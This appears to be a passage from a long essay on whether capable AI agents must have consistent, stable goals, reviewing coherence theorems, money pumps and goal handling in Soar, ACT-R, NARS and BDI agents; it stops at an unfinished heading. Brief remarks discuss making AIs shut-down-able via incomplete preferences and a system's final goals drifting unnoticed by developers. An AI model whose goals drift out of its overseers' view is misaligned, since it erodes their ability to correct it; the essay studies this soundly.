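The numbers come from the agent's choices between gambles. If chocolate ice cream scores 8 and no ice cream scores 0, and someone finds vanilla exactly as good as a 62.5 per cent chance of chocolate, then vanilla scores 5 for them, because 0.625 × 8 = 5.

The theorem puts no limits on what the agent likes. In the pizza example in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the agent could rank three toppings in at least six consistent ways, and any of them would stop it from paying for a series of trades that ends with the topping it started with. The theorem also concerns preferences at one moment, so someone could satisfy all four axioms on Monday and again on Tuesday with every preference reversed.

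The theorem also has no premise about competence or losing money. Anyone who wants to show that capable agents satisfy the axioms needs a separate argument that violating each one is costly. Gustafsson gives money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that finds one outcome so terrible that it will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of it, a 0.01 per cent chance, or any smaller chance. Paying to avoid such small risks may be a bad bargain, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

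### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley objects that none of the results called coherence theorems shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choices that are worse by its own standards. Some of them are not about bad choices. Others concern only beliefs, or assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so much of the case for consistent preferences depends on that assumption.

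In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might not prefer either one to the other. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make them prefer that pile. But if they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a gap in their preferences, which the completeness axiom rules out.

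A trader can try to exploit the gap. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, then swap the album for the same egg plus a one-dollar charge, since in each case they don't prefer what they are giving up. They would end up with the same egg and one dollar less. But they have no preference that requires them to make the second swap. Thornley suggests a simple policy: never choose anything you consider worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, an owner who has given up the egg for free refuses to buy it back. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. An agent with cyclic preferences can't avoid exploitation so easily, because it must at some point refuse a swap that it wants.

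Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered Thornley with a short proof. Suppose that for any two situations there is an amount of money an agent would pay to move from one to the other. If no series of moves can bring the agent back to where it started with less money, then the agent can't have a cycle of preferences like the one over A, B and C. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it rules out only cycles and assumes completeness by putting a price on every move. They ended up agreeing on most of the facts but disagreeing about whether anyone had been making a serious mistake.

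*Why Not Subagents?*, a post co-written by John Wentworth, defends completeness in a different way. Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. He later decided that such an agent could do strictly better, even by its original preferences, if it committed to a more complete set of preferences. This is a good argument against an agent that compares each offer only with what it is holding. It is weaker against an agent that follows Thornley's policy, which already avoids the guaranteed loss.

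Thornley's policy requires memory, though. An agent that forgot it had turned down the egg could make both swaps without noticing anything wrong. So an agent can do without complete preferences, but it needs a reliable record of its own choices, which goal loss could destroy.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes deliberately giving an AI incomplete preferences so that people can shut it down. This doesn't help Loosemore's argument much, because an agent with incomplete preferences may be entirely predictable and doesn't have to be weak, even though it doesn't maximise expected utility.

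### How much does inconsistency cost?

The money pump shows that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money, but not that it will. The loss depends on how often someone offers it the trades. If an agent earns $100 a day and loses $3 each time it goes round the cycle, it keeps $97 at one cycle a day and $70 at ten. At 34 cycles a day, it loses more than it earns. If nobody offers it the trades, it keeps the whole $100.

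Bales gives several reasons to expect a low rate of exploitation. A would-be exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and own the right goods. Someone in that position could also use fraud, threats or a better understanding of the stock market, which also work on agents with consistent preferences.

Making an agent consistent also takes engineering time and computation. If engineers could spend a month either removing the cycle, which would save $3 a day, or making the agent 10 per cent better at its job, which would earn another $10 a day, they should leave the cycle in place. And no computer could calculate exact expected utilities over a sufficiently detailed description of the world, so any real system will have to approximate them.

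Competition might still weed out inconsistent agents eventually. Levine thinks it may favour agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. But this process could take a long time. A business that grew by 9.7 per cent a year instead of 10 would be only about 5 per cent smaller after twenty years, and many other factors could matter more.

Bales notes that some very successful institutions are exploitable in this way. Suppose a company's board has three members and decides by majority vote. Alice ranks the options Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies in very competitive markets still use majority votes, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages.

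Bales concludes, more modestly, that these pressures will push advanced AI systems closer to maximising expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet or where others are likely to exploit them. That seems right, but the systems could still be very inconsistent in other situations. We need experiments rather than theorems to find out how consistent present-day AI models are.

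### Changing goals from day to day

An agent whose goals change can lose out even when no trader exploits it. Suppose it has two projects that each take ten days' work, and it cares only about the first on odd days and only about the second on even days. If it loses no progress when it switches, it finishes the first project on day 19 and the second on day 20. An agent that did one project and then the other would finish them on days 10 and 20. The alternating agent does the same amount of work but gets one result nine days later.

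Now suppose work on each project undoes work on the other. A traveller stands halfway between two towns, each ten days' walk away, and walks east on odd days and west on even days. The traveller is back at the start every second evening and never reaches either town.

Many real projects fall somewhere in between, because work decays when nobody attends to it. Say that each project loses a fraction d of a day's progress on every day off. After k days of work on it, a project has advanced by k − (k − 1)d days. Setting this equal to ten gives

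k = (10 − d) / (1 − d)

If nothing decays, k is 10 and the agent finishes both projects in 20 days. If half a day's progress decays, k is 19 and it needs 38 days. If nine-tenths decays, k is 91 and it needs 182 days. As d approaches 1, the time grows without limit. So the same habit of changing goals can be anywhere from almost harmless to ruinous, depending on how much progress decays.

The length of each phase matters too. If the traveller changed direction only every ten days, they would reach the eastern town within the first ten.

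The alternating agent may satisfy all four axioms at any given moment, so its changes in preference over time don't conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Bales makes a similar point about democracies. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z and the one after that Z to X, and a patient rival could in principle exploit this. Yet democracies have survived fierce international competition. They may benefit from inheriting much of what earlier governments built, such as roads and schools.

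### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Shah's best-known objection is that everything maximises expected utility in some sense, so knowing that an agent does so tells us nothing. This is the opposite of objecting that capable agents may fail to maximise it.

For any agent, we can invent a utility function that gives a point for doing exactly what the agent does in each situation and nothing for doing anything else. The agent maximises this function perfectly. The traveller who never arrives scores a point for walking east on each odd day and west on each even day. Bales applies the same reasoning to a money pump, in which an agent pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. The agent may value a banana more at the first moment, a carrot more at the second and an apple more at the third, in which case it got what it wanted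 each time.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. An agent can therefore maximise a utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but incomplete.

Gustafsson blocks the trick with a rule that two outcomes count as the same if it would be irrational to care about the difference between them. An apple at three o'clock is then the same outcome as an apple at one o'clock, unless there is some good reason to care about the time. This is a reasonable rule for judging whether a person is rational. But anyone who wants to predict what a machine will do has to find out what it actually cares about, and they can't learn that from the rule or the theorem.

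Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that these arguments still give reason to think goal-directed behaviour is more likely, though not guaranteed. The effect depends on the preferences an agent actually has. Training could supply some of those preferences. As Levine notes, developers commonly train AI agents with reinforcement learning. If the reward depends on arriving somewhere, training will tend to eliminate walking back and forth. But Levine adds that a trained agent often doesn't adopt the reward as its own goal.

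The best reply to Shah, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is that an agent usually has to do many things that add up in order to have a large effect on the world. A person who takes 10,000 one-metre steps in the same direction ends up ten kilometres away. If each step goes in a random direction, the typical distance is only √10,000 = 100 metres. Both walkers maximise some utility function, but the first typically gets about 100 times as far. So if an agent regularly brings about large and unlikely results, such as building bridges or winning wars, we can infer that its actions were coordinated somehow.

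This reply partly supports the critics of AI risk, because an agent whose goals changed at every step would achieve very little. But even partly stable goals can help a lot. Over 10,000 one-metre steps, a walker who picks a new random direction every hundred steps will typically get √100 × 100 = 1,000 metres away, ten times as far as one who picks a new direction at every step. Something other than the walker's own goals could also coordinate the steps, such as a walled road that keeps almost anyone going the same way. And some large effects need very few steps, such as starting a forest fire with a match.

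### What this means for the three versions

None of this supports the claim that any degree of competence requires consistent preferences. An agent that loses $3 out of every $100 because its preferences are inconsistent is still good at its job, and company boards show that such cases are not purely hypothetical.

The examples of the traveller and the walker give the long-task version some support, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not. The more progress a task loses when it is interrupted, the more it needs steady direction. A week of answering unrelated customer emails may need hardly any from one email to the next, while a week of negotiations may fail if the negotiator wants something different each morning. In both cases, a written brief could provide the direction.

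Bales gives a reason to doubt that an AI able to redesign itself would make its own preferences consistent, even though open-ended self-improvement is where the theorems might seem to matter most. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is building a successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to drop or reverse one of these preferences, for example by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which the first AI regards as paying to make things worse. So the AI can't simply regard consistency as an improvement, though it may have other reasons to try to keep its goals from changing.

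The improvement could also continue while the final goal changed, because faster computers and better algorithms are useful for almost any purpose. Even the traveller who can't choose between the two towns could save up for a horse, because it would help with the journey to either one.

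## How do working cognitive architectures cope with unstable goals?

Programmers had been building goal stacks for about half a century when Loosemore said that nobody had tried one on goals as vague as "improve thyself", though their goals were more modest. Many of these stacks were part of a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, choice and learning, meant to support many tasks. Goals caused problems in some of these architectures, and the designers recorded what went wrong and what the fixes required. Those records are better evidence about goal stacks than an argument about an imaginary machine, though the systems were much simpler than the AI Loosemore had in mind.

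### Working backwards from a goal

One of the earliest programs of this type was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. Anderson (1993) traces to Newell and Simon the standard picture of problem solving, in which a solver starts in one state and moves through others until it reaches one that satisfies the goal. In a maze, for example, the states are the solver's possible locations.

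The General Problem Solver chose its steps by means-ends analysis. It looked for a difference between the current state and the goal, and picked an action that would reduce it. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a subgoal. In the parcel errand, for example, the woman reduces her distance from the post office by cycling, and mending the flat tyre becomes a subgoal because she can't cycle until it's fixed.

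Altmann and Trafton point out that early researchers mostly wanted to know how the structure of a task shapes behaviour, so they assumed perfect memory for goals. This was a reasonable simplification, but it ignored that the world may change while a program is working on a subgoal, and that the program may forget the goal it was supposed to return to.

### Soar and the outdated subgoal

Changes in the world caused trouble for Soar, an architecture that Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s. At each decision, Soar selects an operator, a step such as "put the block down". If it can't carry out the step directly, it reaches an impasse and creates a substate, a separate workspace with the goal of resolving the impasse. An impasse inside that workspace creates another substate, so the goals form a stack. By convention, the original task is at the top and each new subtask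 is below it, the reverse of the order in the errand example.

TacAir-Soar, a large Soar program that flew simulated military aircraft, had more than 450 subtasks, and its stack was sometimes more than ten levels deep. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) uses it to explain how a stack can go wrong. A pilot agent allowed to use deadly force should attack offensively if friendly planes equal or outnumber enemy planes, and defensively if they don't. Suppose it counts two friendly planes and three enemy planes, and chooses a defensive attack. Then one enemy plane flees. The sides are now equal, so under its rules, the agent should now attack offensively. But its stored count of enemy planes is still three, so it continues to fight defensively.

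Soar automatically withdraws simple conclusions when the reasons for them disappear. It can't do this with a running count, because each total replaces the one before, so the program has to store the number until something removes it. As a partial safeguard, older versions of Soar listed the facts that had led to each subtask and closed the subtask if one of those facts changed. But they never added to the list, so it didn't cover facts that the agent used later. Programmers could write extra rules to remove outdated assumptions, but they would have to foresee every way a change at one level could undermine the reasoning at another.

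Soar's developers first tried recording the reasons for each stored assumption separately. In a flight simulator, this at least doubled the agent's reasoning time, and the records kept growing as it flew. Another architecture, Theo, avoided outdated assumptions by not storing any, so it generally couldn't remember what it had seen earlier.

Wray and Laird's solution, dynamic hierarchical justification, is cruder than recording every reason separately but takes much less computation. Soar keeps one list of facts for each subtask and adds to it whenever a new assumption depends on something at a higher level. If anything on the list changes, Soar deletes the subtask and everything below it, then restarts the subtask if it is still needed. The pilot agent would discard its count and recount all the planes, including those that hadn't moved.

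Wray and Laird compared the old and revised versions in two simulated worlds. In the first, an agent with a gripper built a tower of three blocks from each of 981 starting layouts. In the second, a lead pilot and a wingman flew a patrol for ten simulated minutes, with about fifty runs for each pilot and version.

| Test | Measure | Old Soar | Revised Soar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Rules in the program | 188 | 175 |
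| Blocks | Average decisions per tower | 87 | 141 |
| Blocks | Average processing time per tower | 413 ms | 392 ms |
| Patrol | Rules in the program | 591 | 539 |
| Patrol, lead pilot | Average processing time per run | 1,683 ms | 1,030 ms |
| Patrol, wingman | Average processing time per run | 12,576 ms | 2,175 ms |
| Patrol | Average delay before firing at a plane in range | 0.27 s | 0.95 s |

The revised blocks agent made 62 per cent more decisions because it kept dropping subtasks and choosing them again. For example, picking up a block made it reselect the task it had picked the block up for. It still used slightly less processing time, though Wray and Laird attribute this to details of how Soar matches its rules and don't expect it in every domain.

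The wingman improved partly as a side effect of the conversion. The researchers had to change, delete or move about 40 per cent of the pilots' rules to make them work with the new mechanism. One change moved the steering commands to the top level, where every subtask could consult them. The wingman then stopped sending the same command twice, which it had sometimes done because one subtask had no access to what another had done.

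The slower missile launch is a drawback of interruption. The agent kept restarting parts of the launch as the target moved, so it aimed more accurately but took longer to fire. In these simulations the delay didn't let any more planes escape, but it might against a faster opponent.

In an informal test, the experimenters placed block 3 under block 2 while the blocks agent was holding block 2 and looking for somewhere to put it. The old agent failed because its programmers had assumed that blocks stay where they are. The revised agent had no extra knowledge about moving blocks, but it dropped the outdated subtask and put block 2 on block 3, as the finished tower required.

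The repair also created a problem, which Wray and Laird illustrate with a cook who should turn off the stove before leaving for the hospital with an injured child. If the agent deletes the cooking subtask and everything stored in it, it may have no record that the stove is on. Programmers therefore have to store such facts at the top level, which Soar never deletes automatically. To protect a step that must not be interrupted, they can also copy the relevant facts to the top level and make the subtask use only the copies. This commits the agent to part of a plan, and how much commitment is wise depends on how quickly the world changes.

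In all of these examples, the pilot's final goal stayed the same but a subgoal lasted too long. The fix was to make subgoals less stable. The revised agents abandoned and rebuilt their subgoals much more often, and did most things at least as well. They could do this because the top level still held the main task and anything they needed to remember. The mechanism had been part of the released version of Soar for more than three years when the paper appeared.

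### ACT-R and the goal that nobody forgets

The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues designed the ACT-R architecture as a theory of the human mind, so it is supposed to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their successes. Its goal stack was too reliable for this. *Interrupting Problem Solving*, a study of how interruptions affect people doing puzzles, explains that the stack made a goal available instantly and without error, however long it had been suspended.

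Altmann and Trafton cite experiments in which people took up their goals in quite idiosyncratic orders when the task allowed it, rather than always returning to the newest one as a stack predicts. People also systematically forget certain kinds of goals, which researchers had found hard to explain by adjusting the stack. When people do return to their goals in the order a stack predicts, they can often work out that order from what is in front of them.

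Altmann and Trafton therefore switched off ACT-R's stack and treated goals like any other memories. In their model, each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs behaviour. A goal's activation *m* is

m = ln(n / √T)

where *n* is the number of times the system has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time since it first stored it. The model assumes that the system can retrieve a goal once every tenth of a second. If it spends one second rehearsing a goal, then n is 10, T is 1 and m is ln 10, or about 2.3. If it then does something else for eight seconds, T rises to 9 and m falls to ln(10/3), or about 1.2. A new goal that has just had one second of rehearsal will now be stronger and take over.

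More rehearsal makes a goal easier to remember but harder to leave behind. If the system rehearses the first goal for four seconds, its activation twelve seconds later is ln(40/√16), again about 2.3. The first goal is then as strong as the new one, and because activation fluctuates randomly, the system will act on the wrong goal about half the time. Altmann and Trafton consider some decay useful because it stops a system from getting stuck on an old goal.

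A faded goal needs a cue to revive it. The cue has to be present when the person sets the goal aside, so that the two become linked, and again when the person needs to resume it. A woman who puts a parcel by the front door before answering the telephone is using such a cue.

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose four discs are on peg A and the largest has to go to peg C. The third disc from the top must first go to B, which requires moving the second to C, which requires moving the smallest to B. Only the smallest can move now, so the solver has to remember the other three goals or work them out again later.

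The data came from an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues. With four discs, people paused for almost ten seconds before their first move but made most later moves in two or three seconds. On trials that people solved without a wasted move, the model accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the average time per move with four discs and 95 per cent with five. To check that memory for goals contributed to this fit, Altmann and Trafton disabled the model's ability to retrieve goals, so it often had to plan again from the largest misplaced disc. The figure for five discs then fell to 52 per cent.

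A competing model with a goal stack fitted the times equally well, so we can't use them to choose between the two. Mistakes are more informative. The stack model always solves the puzzle in the fewest possible moves, which is 15 with four discs and 31 with five. People took an average of 19.2 and 53.5. Altmann and Trafton's model, which they hadn't adjusted to fit the mistakes, predicted 17.7 and 50.6. These predictions are within 10 per cent of the observed totals, but the fit is looser for wasted moves alone. The model predicted 2.7 wasted moves with four discs and 19.6 with five, while people made 4.2 and 22.5.

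Other experiments support the idea that retrieving a goal takes time. John Anderson and Scott Douglass (2001) also replaced the stack with ordinary memories, although in their model each subgoal carries a pointer to the goal it serves, so the right goal can fade but a wrong one can't take its place. According to Hodgetts and Jones, they found that retrieval was the most critical factor in 15-move problems. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people solving a similar puzzle, the Tower of London, and found that they took longer to resume after longer or more complex interruptions. In further experiments, people resumed faster when they had a brief chance to prepare before the interruption, and more slowly when the visual cues changed while they were away. Altmann and Trafton's model predicts these results.

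The model doesn't explain why people are often slower to return to a task they have only just left, since it implies that a recent goal should be easier to retrieve. Altmann and Trafton acknowledge this and note that the goal stack can't explain it either.

People who forgot a subgoal in the Tower of Hanoi usually still solved the puzzle, but with extra moves. They could rebuild the plan from the final goal and the positions of the discs, which they could still see. Forgetting would do much more harm in a task where the only record of progress was in their heads, such as adding up a long column of figures without writing anything down.

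### NARS and goals that outlive their purpose

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is an architecture by the computer scientist Pei Wang. Its final goals are less secure than those of the Soar agents, and Wang thinks they have to be. He designed NARS on the assumption that a general AI will never have enough knowledge or computing resources for everything it has to do. His lecture notes, *NARS as an AGI*, say that such a system may have conflicting, competing and changing goals, so it needs a way to measure how strongly it desires each outcome.

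At each step, NARS selects a task to work on. Tasks with a high priority get more turns, but each task's priority gradually decays. When memory runs short, the system deletes the tasks with the lowest priority. It also derives new goals by combining existing goals with its beliefs. For example, if it has the goal of healthy tomatoes and has learned that moist soil makes tomatoes healthy, it may derive the goal of keeping the soil moist.

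NARS doesn't act on a new goal straight away, because this might undermine a more important one. As Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains, the new goal first adjusts a desire-value, which summarises the evidence for and against wanting some outcome. The value has two parts. Frequency, *f*, is the share of the evidence that is favourable, and confidence, *c*, rises towards 1 as evidence accumulates. NARS combines them as

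d = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

and pursues the outcome only if *d* is above a threshold. Suppose that three equally weighty considerations favour opening the greenhouse window. Then f is 1, and if c is 0.75, d is 0.875. If NARS then finds three equally weighty reasons to keep the window shut, f falls to 0.5 and so does d, however confident the system is. With a threshold of 0.6, NARS would open the window in the first case and leave it alone in the second.

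Even when NARS weighs the evidence in this way, derived goals can still diverge from the goals they came from. NARS treats "keep the soil moist" as a goal in its own right rather than as a means to "healthy tomatoes". If the weather turns cold and constant watering starts to rot the roots, the derived goal can harm the tomatoes it was meant to help. It can also survive after the system has deleted the original goal. The system's final goal has then changed from growing healthy tomatoes to keeping the soil moist.

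Wang calls this goal alienation and gives several reasons to think it is inevitable. A system derives its goals from beliefs, and beliefs based on limited experience can be wrong. Even if keeping the soil moist was the right goal in June, the system can't be certain it will still be right in November. Remembering why it adopted each goal, and checking those reasons every time it acts, would take too many resources. And a derived goal may turn out to be useful for something else, so deleting it along with its parent goal would often be wasteful.

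One solution is to let the system derive only goals that provably fit the original ones. Wang accepts that programmers could do this, but thinks the result would be like a conventional computer, which does only what its users literally ask. Wang compares the independence of derived goals to what the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy, in which people come to value an activity for its own sake after first doing it for another reason. In the book, Wang suggests that this is how people came to enjoy art, music and games.

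In a LessWrong discussion of the 2012 paper, one commenter asked whether Wang meant that any practical method of deriving goals will produce inconsistencies, or that inconsistencies are desirable. Wang's answer seems to be that inconsistencies are an unavoidable by-product of something desirable. A system has to be free to find new means to its ends, and it will sometimes choose means that don't work.

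This supports a weaker conclusion than Wang draws. If a system has limited knowledge, nobody can guarantee that its subgoals will always serve their purpose. But a system can make mistakes about its subgoals and still keep track of what they are for. "Keep the soil moist, for the sake of the tomatoes" takes only slightly more memory than "keep the soil moist", and it gives the system a reason to stop watering when the roots begin to rot. The revised version of Soar does something similar when it deletes a subtask whose basis has changed. Its developers found that recording the reasons for every assumption took too many resources, which supports Wang's point, but keeping one list for each subtask was practical. Limited resources therefore make it hard to track every goal's purpose perfectly, but they still allow partial tracking, so letting derived goals become independent in NARS is partly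 a design choice.

Soar had an easier job than the system Wang has in mind, however. It needed to keep track of its reasons for ten minutes, in a domain that programmers had already divided into subtasks. A system that learned for years in an open environment might have millions of goals derived from beliefs it had since revised or forgotten. Nobody knows whether a method like Soar's would still be computationally practical on that scale.

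In the book, Wang suggests that competition between a general AI's goals may, in the long run, produce a relatively stable set that acts as part of the system's personality. Wang does not expect the goals to change chaotically. If so, a system could end up with steady goals that its designers never gave it. Neither the 2012 paper nor this part of the book reports an experiment showing how often this happens or how long it takes.

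### Did goal stacks fail in the way Loosemore predicted?

Loosemore was right that a goal stack is a fragile way to control behaviour, but he expected it to fail by interpreting vague goals erratically. The old Soar agents failed instead by keeping an interpretation that no longer fitted the facts. Wray and Laird fixed this without giving up the stack.

Altmann and Trafton, like Anderson and Douglass, gave up the goal stack because they wanted to explain human behaviour, not because a machine with a stack had broken down. A stack retains goals far better than people do, which is a good reason for a psychologist to abandon it, but an engineer who only wants a machine to finish its work might see perfect memory as an advantage.

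Designers have also kept a hierarchy of goals without a growing stack. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes Edmund, an agent that controls a simulated animal. When Edmund moves from a plan to one part of it, it attends to that part in place of the plan, so no stack builds up. When the part ends, Edmund returns to the most basic drive behind it and chooses again from there. The animal has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid other hazards, groom itself, sleep at home and mate, and its score is the number of times it mates in its life.

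Bryson compared Edmund with a system in which every motive is always active and influences the choice of the next action. That system is a little like Loosemore's alternative to a goal stack, since many influences together push the animal towards actions that satisfy several needs at once. Edmund outperformed it, even though it had been the best of five designs in an earlier study of the same simulated world. This result counts against the idea that an agent with many conflicting goals can be competent only if all of them influence every choice. But one comparison in one simulated world, by the designer of the winning system, can't settle which approach is better in general.

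None of these systems tests Loosemore's main prediction, because none of them had to work out what a goal like "improve thyself" means. The pilots' programmers had already specified when to attack offensively, when to attack defensively and when just to scare the enemy away. Missing rules didn't make the systems behave randomly. For instance, the old blocks agent had no rules for starting a task with a block already in its gripper, so it couldn't solve problems that began that way.

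The systems were also far from generally intelligent. The Soar pilots were competent in one kind of simulated mission, and the ACT-R models solved puzzles that took at most 31 moves when solved without mistakes. Their success doesn't count against Loosemore's argument, since he accepted that stacks work for specific goals. It also doesn't show whether a stack could support the range of abilities a person has, or whether its goals would survive if the system redesigned itself.

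The Soar case shows why it would be risky to rely on unstable goals to keep an AI weak. An agent that fights according to an outdated count performs badly, so its developers have a reason to find and fix the fault. They have much less reason to look for a change in its final goal that leaves performance intact. If the greenhouse system starts to treat watering as an end in itself, and the extra water happens to suit the tomatoes, nobody will notice a problem until the weather changes.

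## How firmly should an agent hold to its plans?

The revised Soar pilots dropped outdated subgoals sooner than the old ones did, but they took longer to fire. Other researchers have measured this trade-off directly by building agents that differ mainly in how readily they reconsider their plans and seeing which ones score best. Most used the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which describes an agent by what it takes to be true, what it would like to happen and what it has settled on doing. For example, someone may want both to go to a concert and to have an early night. Once she decides on the concert, going to it is an intention, though she may still have both desires.

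Engineers have used the model for demanding work. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) mentions BDI systems for monitoring spacecraft and managing the flow of aircraft arriving at an airport.

### Why have intentions at all?

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that real agents can't act on beliefs and desires alone, working out at every moment which available act has the highest expected utility. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) explains that this calculation takes time, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. An agent with limited computing power therefore has to settle some questions and mostly leave them settled.

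Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there and ignore options that would make her miss it. Her plan doesn't need to be complete. She can decide to buy a book on the way back and choose which credit card to use later.

Bratman and his co-authors propose a design in which a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans. Some options are important enough to override the filter, and the agent then weighs them against the plan, which it may still keep. An agent that stops to weigh such an option is being cautious, and one that ignores it is being bold. Their example is Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. It sets off to fix a faulty display, carrying a new picture tube because it assumes the old one has burnt out.

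| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | How this turns out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Well: it turns up the contrast and saves a tube |
| It could repair the old tube, which would be slightly better | Yes | Badly: the thinking costs more than the repair gains |
| It could repair the old tube, but the tube is near the end of its life | Yes | Badly: it thinks it over and fits the new tube anyway |
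| There is a spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Well: thinking would have changed nothing |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two would be easy | No | Badly: it misses a cheap improvement |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would delay important work | No | Well: the improvement isn't worth the delay |

No filter can get all of these cases right, because letting through exactly the options worth changing to would require deliberating about them first. Adjusting Rosie to waste less time deliberating makes it more likely to miss a good option, and vice versa.

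On this account, stable plans reduce how much an agent has to deliberate. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a critical review of this research, Cariani points out that an agent with effectively unlimited computing power for its task wouldn't need a separate filter, because it could constantly deliberate from scratch. So a faster thinker may need less stable plans, provided its environment doesn't speed up too. This is a problem for the view that the need for stability always grows with ability.

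### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Saying that an agent is committed to a plan doesn't specify when it may give the plan up. Cohen and Levesque (1990) tried to make those conditions explicit in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*. In the strictest version, which they call fanatical commitment, an agent keeps a chosen goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. In a looser version, relativized commitment, the agent can also drop the goal if some specified condition is met. For example, a woman might intend to post a parcel only as long as her friend still wants it.

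Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, formulated the conditions slightly differently. Their logic represents the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. They define three types of commitment to bringing about a state of affairs φ.

| Type of agent | It keeps the intention until | If the post office closes for good |
|---|---|---|
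| Blind | it believes φ | It keeps intending to post the parcel there |
| Single-minded | it believes φ, or no longer believes φ is possible | It gives up once it learns of the closure |
| Open-minded | it believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | It gives up once it learns of the closure |

The open-minded agent gives up in this example because, in Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can only have goals it believes it can achieve. Anything an agent intends must also be one of its goals. A single-minded agent therefore can't lose interest in posting the parcel while it still believes it can post it. Only the open-minded agent can stop because it has come to want something else. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed type, which is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen.

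Rao and Georgeff prove that a single-minded agent will achieve what it intends if it performs only intended actions, has true beliefs and doesn't forget that success is possible. Persistence alone is therefore not enough, and true beliefs about the future are a lot to ask of any agent. They concede that some of their simpler theorems are less useful than one would like. One is that a blind agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. This follows from the assumption that no agent keeps an intention forever, and the proof doesn't require the agent to act on its intention.

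### The control loop

A BDI agent repeats a short cycle of observing, sometimes reconsidering, and acting. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, give a version of it that looks roughly like this:

```
repeat forever:
    observe the world and update beliefs
    if reconsider(beliefs, intentions):      <-- reconsideration
        options    = find_options(beliefs, intentions)
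        intentions = choose(beliefs, options, intentions)
        if the plan no longer suits the intentions:
            plan = make_plan(beliefs, intentions)
    if the plan has steps left:
        do the next step and remove it from the plan
```

If `reconsider` always returns "yes", the agent deliberates before every step. If it returns "yes" only when the plan has run out, the agent finishes every plan it starts. Experimenters can therefore vary an agent's commitment to its plans by changing only `reconsider`.

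Parsons and colleagues demonstrate the loop in a simulated factory, where a robot called Milou has to fetch potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. It heads for A first because A is nearer, but finds the main door closed. The only other way in is along a corridor that is usually full of boxes. The navigation software rates how adequate its current route is from 0 to 1, and gives the corridor about 0.2. The low rating makes Milou reconsider, and it goes to B instead. When it comes back, the door is still closed and the rating drops again. Milou reconsiders, finds no alternative this time, and takes the corridor.

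In earlier work, two of the same researchers had called an agent optimal if it deliberates whenever doing so will change its intentions, and only then. By that standard, Milou was right to stop and think the first time and wrong the second time. But a robot usually can't tell which case it is in until it has done the thinking, so the definition describes an ideal but not how to reach it.

### Holes that appear and disappear

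Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a world whose speed researchers could control, so they could test how much an agent gains from commitment to its plans. An agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles. Each hole is worth a certain number of points, and holes appear and disappear as the agent works. The grid stands in for something like an office where a robot delivers messages. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment.

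Cariani explains how their agent decided what to do. In the more sophisticated of two versions, it estimated the value of a hole by dividing the hole's points by a measure of the work involved:

value = points / (distance from agent to hole + 2 × total distance from hole to the tiles needed)

A 60-point hole six squares away that needs two tiles, at distances of two and three squares from it, scores 60 / (6 + 2 × 5) = 3.75. Calculating this for every hole after every change would take time, so the filter used a quicker test. A new hole could interrupt the agent only if it was worth at least a set number of points more than the current one. With a threshold of 20, an agent filling a 50-point hole would ignore a new 60-point hole but stop to consider an 80-point one.

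### Kinny and Georgeff's experiment

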